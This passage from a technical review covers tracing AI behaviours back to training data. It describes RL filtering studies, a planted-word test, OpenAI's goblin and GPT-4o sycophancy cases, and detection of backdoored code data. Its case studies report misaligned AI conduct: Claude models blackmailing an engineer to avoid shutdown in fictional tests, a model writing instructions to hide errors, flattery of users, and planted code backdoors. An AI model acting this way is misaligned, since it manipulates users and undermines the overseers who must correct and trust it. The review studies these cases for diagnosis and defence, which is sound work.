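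The same comparison can identify the experiences responsible for an agent's poor performance, and switching off their influence can improve that performance. But the estimate leaves the other stored experiences unchanged, so it is closer to a replay effect than to a recollection effect.

PPO keeps no such store, because it discards its buffer of records after each round. Hu and colleagues score each record within its own round. They need the policy's parameters at the start of the round and the buffer, including the advantage estimates. The score is the dot product of two gradients, one for the training objective on the record and one for the query, as in TracIn. The query can be the log-probability of an action or a stand-in for the agent's return:

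q = average over the buffer of [ log π(action) × advantage estimate ]

This number rises when the policy favours actions that turned out better than expected.

One experiment traced how an agent in a simulated motorway learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, whatever the traffic was like. Later, the most influential records came mainly from situations that resembled the one being traced. Once the agent had nearly finished learning, most scores were close to zero and noise determined the ranking. An investigator who has only the last buffer may therefore find nothing, even if the behaviour has a clear origin in earlier rounds.

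As a test, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from a single round and retrained from the start of that round, which consistently improved performance. They then filtered the records in every round. Across their environments, the agents needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while removing records at random did worse than removing none. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter of the original. Hu and colleagues tried several filtering strengths and reported the best, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also state that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

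Liu and colleagues follow an experience's effect through later rounds. Leaving out a record shifts the parameters slightly, and they track the shift with this rule:

shift after an update = A · (shift before the update) + B · (shift at the start of the round)

A is the matrix I − ηH from the unrolling formula in the section on individual examples, which describes how later training shrinks or amplifies the shift. B accounts for the change in the data by multiplying the push each record in the batch gives the parameters by how much more often the changed policy would have produced that record. This amounts to the reweighting of recorded runs from the previous section, simplified for very small changes. The method needs the parameters, buffers and batch order for every round it covers.

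In the two-round retraining tests mentioned in the previous section, the linear datamodelling score for a four-legged robot called Ant was 0.19 with or without B, compared with 0.06 for TracIn. For the running robot, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. These are clear improvements on TracIn, but the scores still predict the results of retraining poorly.

Liu and colleagues also used the version without B to filter training data. Their procedure trains an agent for up to five rounds, scores all the records, drops the most harmful and repeats those rounds without them. On average, agents trained this way needed 42.8% fewer rollouts to match ordinary PPO. Their best average return for Ant was 1,643, though this varied a lot between runs, compared with 734 for PPO and 862 for Hu and colleagues' filter. Because the procedure trains twice, it took slightly longer than PPO on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake.

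### Replaying every update of a driving agent

For a small enough agent, there is no need to estimate the replay effect. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated car whose policy is a table. For every combination of a few rounded measurements, such as speed and distance to an obstacle, the table holds a value for each of nine actions, and the car takes the action with the highest value. Each experience updates one entry Q(s, a):

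Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ reward + γ · (best value in the next state) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the step size and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less.

They recorded the starting table and every update, including its step size, so repeating the updates in order reproduces the trained table exactly. They then repeated the updates with changes to the "bad experiences", meaning updates that involved a collision, leaving the road or a lesser hazard. One version skipped these updates. Another kept them but removed the penalty from the reward, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the event itself.

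Training had six stages of increasing difficulty. In three of them, the changes made almost no difference. In the other three, this is how often the car reached its goal from 40 starting positions:

| Stage | All updates | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the penalties did at least as much harm as skipping the experiences. Without a penalty, a dangerous action still earns a reward for moving forward, so the agent may come to favour it.

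Part of the damage in the full task may come from the amount of data removed, because bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the log and Irfan and colleagues did not try removing equally many ordinary updates. Skipping an update can also leave an entry at its starting value. In a small test problem about walking along a cliff, the agent without bad experiences kept stepping off the edge because the value of doing so was still zero, whereas it was −109 when those experiences were included.

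The explanations of single decisions are more convincing. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 states in which the original agent would have acted differently from an altered agent that failed shortly afterwards. For each state, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original agent's choice if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. In 46 states they found a group that made it choose the failing agent's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. However, 26 states also had ordinary experiences of the failing agent's action, and removing those changed the choice in 6 of them, so the bad experiences were not always the only cause.

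In one case, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. The explanation was an experience from episode 435 of its training, in which driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. The value of steering left and braking was 6.14 higher than that of driving straight on. Without the experience, it was 1.49 lower than that of driving straight on, and with the experience but not its penalty, it was 0.48 higher. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the difference, but the agent would have steered left and braked even without the penalty.

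Irfan and colleagues also let an altered agent drive up to such a decision, then handed control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three of nine cases, and in none when they had removed the experiences that explained its choice. The other six handovers came too late to prevent the failure.

These are replay effects, and without the accident in episode 435 the agent would have explored differently afterwards. The results also come from one training run, and many of the agent's choices in the full task were almost ties, which a single update can reverse. In a neural network, unlike a table, an update for one state also changes the values of other states, so the investigator would have to estimate each effect or repeat the training run. Irfan and colleagues suggest testing approximate methods on tables like theirs, where the right answer is known.

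### Choosing rollouts for language models

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies the filtering idea to language models that learn to solve problems. Before each update, the method compares each rollout's gradient with the average gradient on a set of worked solutions that people prefer. It drops rollouts whose gradients point away from that average and gives more weight to those whose gradients align with it most closely. The experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about mathematics, physics and everyday behaviour. The paper reports statistically significant improvements in 36 of 45 comparisons. Randomly dropping half the rollouts worked less well.

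The paper also examined what the filter removed. Among rollouts with correct final answers, flawed reasoning was more common in those with negative scores. This suggests that the scores contain some information about quality that the reward misses.

Some of the improvement may come from the worked solutions, which the filter uses throughout training but ordinary PPO doesn't. The significance tests also seem to use five repeated evaluations of each trained model, not five training runs, so they provide little evidence about whether the improvement would recur with another seed.

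*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) proposes using influence functions to select training data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the model's answers to, for example, mathematics problems.

### A planted habit and a control without a target

In October 2026, Nautiyal published BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a language model a known habit, the planted "QZXBT" response from the previous section. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, and while the bonus for the word was in place, only a random half of the rollouts could earn it. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that earned the bonus.

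Nautiyal trained the model with three random seeds. Each training step used 16 rollouts, and he computed one gradient per step, so all 16 received the same score. He ranked the rollouts and took as many from the top as had earned the bonus. The table shows the percentage of these that had really earned it:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
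| Simplified TRAK | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Expected by chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

All the attribution methods do over four times better than chance, but this doesn't show that they can trace the habit. Ranking steps by gradient size (fourth row) uses no information about the habit, yet it reaches 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beats every attribution method on two of the three seeds.

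Ranking by gradient size works because GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts whose rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so the steps in which the model earned bonuses tended to have large gradients. The rankings therefore identify when the model was learning, but not which rollouts taught it the habit. Among the bonus-period steps with nonzero gradients, all the methods scored between 43% and 48%, about the same as a random ranking.

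The methods could hardly have done better within that period, because rollouts from the same step shared a score, and even a perfect ranking of steps would have reached only 55–58%. Nautiyal therefore also computed a gradient for each rollout. The training logs didn't contain the text of the rollouts, so he generated new responses from a copy of the model saved at step 100. He then checked how often a response containing the word scored higher than one without it from the same group, which would happen half the time by chance.

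A simple measure of fluency, the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of a response, did at least as well as every gradient-based score. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model and looked less fluent. After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| Score, corrected for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
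|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The seed 1 model's figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when he generated another set of responses from it. Before the final test, he had specified that gradient direction should clearly beat both guessing and gradient size, but it didn't on any seed. A single run could have supported opposite conclusions, depending on the seed.

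Nautiyal got one consistent result when he computed the gradient for the word alone, instead of for the whole response, and compared it with a target gradient taken from the same word in the model's real responses. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. They were close to zero or negative when he took the target from an artificial response that began with the word. The few tokens that show a habit may have little effect on the gradient of a long response, so scoring tokens could work better than scoring rollouts. But Nautiyal only compared gradients for the same word and did not trace the habit to particular training rollouts.

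BehaviorTrace is a preprint by an independent researcher. It covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word, and for individual rollouts it tests only one kind of attribution score with the fluency correction. It doesn't show that attribution fails for larger models or other algorithms. However, its explanation for why gradient size succeeds follows from how GRPO calculates updates, so other studies that use GRPO should include the same control.

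### Why better training is weaker evidence

The filtering studies show that attribution scores can improve training, while BehaviorTrace found that similar scores could not reliably identify the rollouts that caused a habit. These findings are compatible because a filter can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual records.

Suppose a buffer contains 1,000 records, of which 600 raise the agent's performance by one unit and 400 lower it by one unit. The average effect is 0.20. Suppose also that a score classifies only 55% of each kind correctly. If we drop every record it classifies as harmful, 330 helpful and 180 harmful records remain, and the average effect rises to 0.29. Updates usually average over the records, so each update now helps 47% more. Random filtering would leave the average at 0.20. The filter therefore beats both ordinary training and random filtering, but the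 score is wrong about 45% of the records, so it would often give the wrong explanation of what a particular record did.

Similarly, Liu and colleagues' best return for Ant more than doubled even though the attribution scores they used had a linear datamodelling score of only 0.19. Noise between training runs may partly explain that low figure, but the improvement in training doesn't show that the individual attribution scores are accurate.

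Filtering studies also usually measure the agent's return or its accuracy on test questions, whereas an investigator may want to know why the agent has one particular habit. A record can improve the agent's overall performance without contributing to that habit. Experiences with penalties are not necessarily harmful either, since the driving agent needed its accidents to learn to avoid them.

Poor results from filtering are also weak evidence that the attribution scores are wrong. When Li and colleagues removed the rollouts with the lowest Shapley values, the final return fell from about −16,000 to −222,000. Removing rollouts at random gave −37,000, and removing those with the lowest leave-one-out scores gave −49,000. But a Shapley value averages a rollout's contribution over subsets of every size, so even a correct value can be a poor predictor of what happens when we remove rollouts from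 the full set.

A planted cause is a more direct test because the method's answer can be checked against a list of the responsible rollouts. But Nautiyal acknowledges that searching the rollouts for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the responsible ones without attribution. Attribution would be more useful for a habit such as flattery, which has no distinctive word to search for, but it is also harder to know which rollouts a method should find in that case.

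## What it takes to reconstruct the causes of an agent's behaviour

Unlike Nautiyal, developers investigating an unplanned habit in a deployed language model can't check their answer against a list of the rollouts that caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three such investigations, all into models trained partly by reinforcement learning.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The habit caused no drop in test scores or spike in training metrics, so people had to notice it. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the team to include them in the check. The team found that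 use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

People often spot such problems before software does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

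A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common when users chose the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT offers. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

This narrowed the search to one setting but didn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy setting adds a system prompt (standing instructions) that asks for playful language, and the model might have been following it. OpenAI suspected training because the habit had grown from one model to the next.

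The next step needed records from reinforcement learning. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both invite goblins and earn high rewards. But the reward may have favoured playful answers in general, with goblins merely common in such answers. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same output and having the grader score it again could show whether the word itself raised the reward. This test requires no training, but OpenAI doesn't report running it.

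A slight preference can have a large effect over a long training run. Suppose a model uses a word in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and each update raises the odds of using it by 1%. After 500 updates, the odds are about 145 times as high, and the word appears in about one response in eight.

OpenAI then had to explain why the creatures also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since the reward applied only with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, from which OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. It also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded rollouts contain the word, developers reuse rollouts as written examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then writes the word more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most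 of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction in full.

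The investigation used word counts and reward comparisons. OpenAI mentions no data attribution method and no training run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would show whether the transfer explanation is right, because something else in training could have raised mentions in both conditions. The explanation fits all the published evidence, but it covers only how the habit grew, not why earlier models wrote "goblin" in the first place.

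Researchers have since begun to formalise this kind of comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. According to the paper's summary, discussion of the subject currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

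### Blackmail in tests of Claude

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a more serious behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
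- Claude had generalised badly from other parts of its training, such as those that teach capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from its first, broad training on text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

The researchers now think that gaps in Claude 4's safety training are "largely responsible" for its behaviour in the tests. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools.

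One piece of evidence came from a test that required no training. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had mostly shaped how the model behaves as the character Claude.

For most of the evidence, the researchers trained models on new data and measured the change. Here are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime:

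| Additional training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar transcripts, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much data of this kind | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same chats, without a final step that improved the answers | 19% |

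The advice chats contain no scenario in which the AI itself faces temptation, so their success is hard to explain as practice for the test. In separate experiments, the researchers took a model that had received only its first, broad training and trained it further on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

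These experiments show that adding the right data reduces the behaviour, but they are less conclusive about its cause, because good examples could also outweigh a harmful influence elsewhere in training. Kutasov and colleagues reject the other two explanations because their models, including one that had received none of the new documents, kept improving during reinforcement learning. But these runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they would not have revealed it if tasks that teach capabilities had caused the blackmail.

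A more direct test would leave out the suspected tasks and train again. Kutasov and colleagues give this as an example of the second step in what is now their standard process:

1. Identify the problem and form hypotheses about its cause.
2. Run experiments that test the hypotheses.
3. Look for a remedy that also works on tests unlike the training data.
4. Apply it in a large training run and watch for unexpected effects.

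The third step matters because a behaviour can disappear from a test while its cause remains. Training on scenarios like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader safety training.

The researchers changed the data and retrained the model, but they don't report using influence functions or any other attribution score. Such scores rank the examples in a dataset, so they couldn't have directly identified the suspected cause, which was that the dataset lacked certain examples. At best, they might have shown whether stories about hostile AIs had influenced the blackmail.

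### Flattery in GPT-4o

The most tentative of the three accounts concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer explanation. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened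 its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI does not describe any data attribution, or any retraining with some of the changes left out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the episode as a case where the cause was not obvious even to the developer.

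If the cause was an interaction between changes, testing each change by itself could not have revealed it. Three changes can be on or off in eight combinations, so training each combination with three random seeds takes 24 runs. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations. OpenAI could repair the product without any of these runs by restoring the previous version, which took about a day and worked regardless of the cause.

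### The cost of scores and training runs

None of the three investigations used attribution scores, but we can estimate what those scores would have required. Suppose a developer wants to score 100,000 rollouts by their gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient contains 8 billion numbers and takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number. The table also includes a model with 32 billion parameters, using figures from *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026).

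| Stored for each rollout | Size | Total for 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, full gradient | 16 GB | 1.6 million GB (1.6 petabytes) |
| 8 billion parameters, compressed to 8,192 numbers | 16 KB | 1.6 GB |
| 32 billion parameters, full gradient | 62.4 GB | 6.2 million GB |
| 32 billion parameters, one-bit compression | 115.6 KB | 11.6 GB |

One-bit compression stores only the signs of 2,048 numbers for each part of the network, plus one scale for the whole part. The compression matrices can take more space than the results. For the larger model, they take about 1 GB for each of roughly 450 parts, though the developer needs only one set. Compressing a whole gradient with a single random matrix would be impractical. *Select or Project?* (2026) estimates that the matrix would take up petabytes even for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and instead compresses 113 parts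 of the gradient separately.

Compression solves the storage problem, but the gradients still have to be computed. Heo and colleagues found that computing and storing one gradient per example used the most resources of any part of their method for an 8-billion-parameter model, before they compressed the gradients further. With one-bit compression, the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 0.25 seconds per example, or about seven hours for 100,000 examples, and long agent rollouts would take longer.

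Retraining takes far more resources. If investigators want to test 50 possible causes, such as a reward signal, a dataset or a group of rollouts, leaving out each one in turn with three random seeds takes 150 training runs. Three baseline runs with everything included bring the total to 153. In the grammar study described earlier, retraining took 5,700 GPU-hours even though the models had only 67 million parameters. For an agent, each run also has to generate its own rollouts, because replaying the old ones would miss how changes in the agent's behaviour affect later data.

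Even 153 runs provide only a first screening. If none of the 50 suspects has any effect, the behaviour will still become less common in all three seeds for one suspect in eight, so about six will appear to be causes by chance. The investigators would have to test these again with more seeds.

If a single suspect is responsible, an investigator can find it in fewer runs by leaving out half the suspects at once, checking whether the behaviour disappears, and then repeatedly halving the group that contains the cause. For 50 suspects, this takes at most six rounds, or 18 runs plus the three baselines. The method fails when two suspects can each produce the behaviour alone, since removing one leaves the other in place. It can also mislead when the behaviour needs several changes together, as OpenAI suspected it did in GPT-4o.

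### Where the suspects come from

These calculations start from a list of 50 suspected causes, which has to be drawn up by people who know the system. At OpenAI, people had to think to count mentions of goblins, compare personality settings, and compare rewards for matching outputs. Codex helped with the reward comparison, but only after OpenAI's staff had begun to suspect the training behind the personality settings. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours this took, but the public explanation appeared more than five months after the first count.

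The cause may also lie outside training. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the system prompt. Ranking training examples would not have explained this, so it makes sense to check prompts and other software around the model first. For agents, this includes checking their tools and the web pages or emails they read, which may contain malicious instructions.

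### Records that have to survive

An investigator can only test a suspect if the relevant records still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs of what deployed agents read, wrote and did, together with random seeds, system settings and a change log for each model version. The change log should cover training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding software. Attribution for an agent trained by reinforcement learning needs more detailed records of the training run:

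| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Order of the data, random seeds | Replay the run exactly, or pair it with a changed run |
| Checkpoints | Compute gradients as they were at the time, or restart training partway |
| Full text of rollouts, with action probabilities | Compare outputs for the same task, or reweight the records |
| Each reward signal, stored separately | Find out which signal favoured a behaviour |
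| Every version of each grader | Score an edited output as the original grader would have |
| Change log | Match the start of a behaviour to a change in training |
| Random seed used for compression | Compare stored gradients with those of a new query |

Tracing a behaviour to one reward signal requires a record of the individual signals, not just their sum. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI could not have singled out the signal for the Nerdy personality from the sum alone.

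Developers can easily overlook the random seed used to compress gradients. Liu and colleagues explain in their attribution library's documentation that compressed gradients are comparable only if the random matrices used to compress them came from the same seed. A developer who loses both the seed and the matrices can't match stored gradients to a behaviour discovered later.

Developers also have to keep records long enough to investigate behaviour that is discovered late. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report, describes an OpenAI training run in which a model wrote summaries for later instances of itself and began including instructions to hide errors. OpenAI thinks this happened because misleading answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor detected the behaviour 40 days after the run ended. For comparison, Ezell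 and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and Claude's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its rules. They recommend that developers similarly keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when something needs investigation. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

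Keeping logs of deployed agents for longer can also put users' privacy at risk, since the logs can contain private data. The most useful records of decisions may contain no user data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of design changes, risk assessments and approvals, which can show why a developer chose a particular reward or released a model despite a warning. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

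### A planted backdoor in 47 seconds

In one setting, tracing a behaviour is fast and cheap. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built CodeTracer for language models that complete computer code. An attacker has slipped examples of insecure code into the fine-tuning data, so that the model writes insecure code when it meets a certain trigger. A user reports one such completion, and CodeTracer looks for the examples responsible:

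1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the completion and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, leaving out superficial details such as variable names.
2. A smaller model converts the unsafe code and every function in the training data into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the most similar functions.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

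CodeTracer doesn't use gradients, checkpoints or the compromised model. In the main tests, the fine-tuning data contained 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones (140 for one type of attack). CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, and each case took 47.10 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. CodeTracer remained accurate with 8 million clean files, and when attackers padded the planted code or added comments meant to mislead GPT-4.1.

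In one of the paper's tests, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05%. But there were only 20 planted files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A developer who only wants to clean a dataset can accept losing 40 harmless files, but one who wants to know who planted the code can't treat the list as evidence against whoever contributed each file.

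Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three insecure patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. It adds that the same language model writes the description and judges the candidates, so a mistake in the description may carry over into the judgement.

### Finding a suspect and proving a cause

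CodeTracer works well because the planted examples contain the same insecure code that the model later produces, there are few of them, and the dataset is fixed. Gao and colleagues also assume that a backdoor is responsible, and leave other causes, such as unbalanced data, out of scope. They name agents as a promising direction for future work, but expect tracing to be even harder there.

Each of the three investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic lacked at least one of these advantages. Goblins were as easy to search for as insecure code, but the examples that contained them were partly a product of the habit, so finding them did not reveal where the habit started. Flattery has no distinctive word to search for, and OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause it. The explanation for blackmail was missing data, which cannot be found by searching the training data.

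Simple methods can also work when nobody has disguised the cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. They scored the examples with data attribution and, separately, by how harmful the text was, then filtered the data and retrained. Both scores could identify influential examples. The attribution scores worked best for the model used to compute them. This favours attribution for questions about one particular model, but a developer screening for openly harmful data may not need it. Judging examples by their text worked much less well in the Phantom Transfer experiments, where the bias was too slight to see in any one document.

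Finding a possible cause of a behaviour takes little compute because it only requires searching or comparing existing records. Proving that it had an effect requires training a new model without it. CodeTracer's 47 seconds cover only the search. The claim that the identified files caused the insecure code rests on the removal test, which requires another round of fine-tuning. That is practical for a small model and 80,000 files. To prove that the Nerdy reward caused the spread of goblins, OpenAI would have to repeat part of its reinforcement learning without the reward, generate new rollouts with the resulting model, and build new fine-tuning data from them.

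Goodfire has shown that outsiders can trace a behaviour that nobody planted to training examples and test the link by retraining. It studied OLMo 2, a language model with public training data and checkpoints, and grouped patterns in the model's training on preferred and rejected answers without specifying a behaviour in advance. A person then had to pick out the worrying groups. One involved a tendency to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distraction. Retraining without the responsible examples reduced this behaviour by 63%, swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, and removing all data from the models that had written the problematic answers reduced it by 85%. Goodfire says it can't extend these retraining tests beyond OLMo until other developers release their data and checkpoints.
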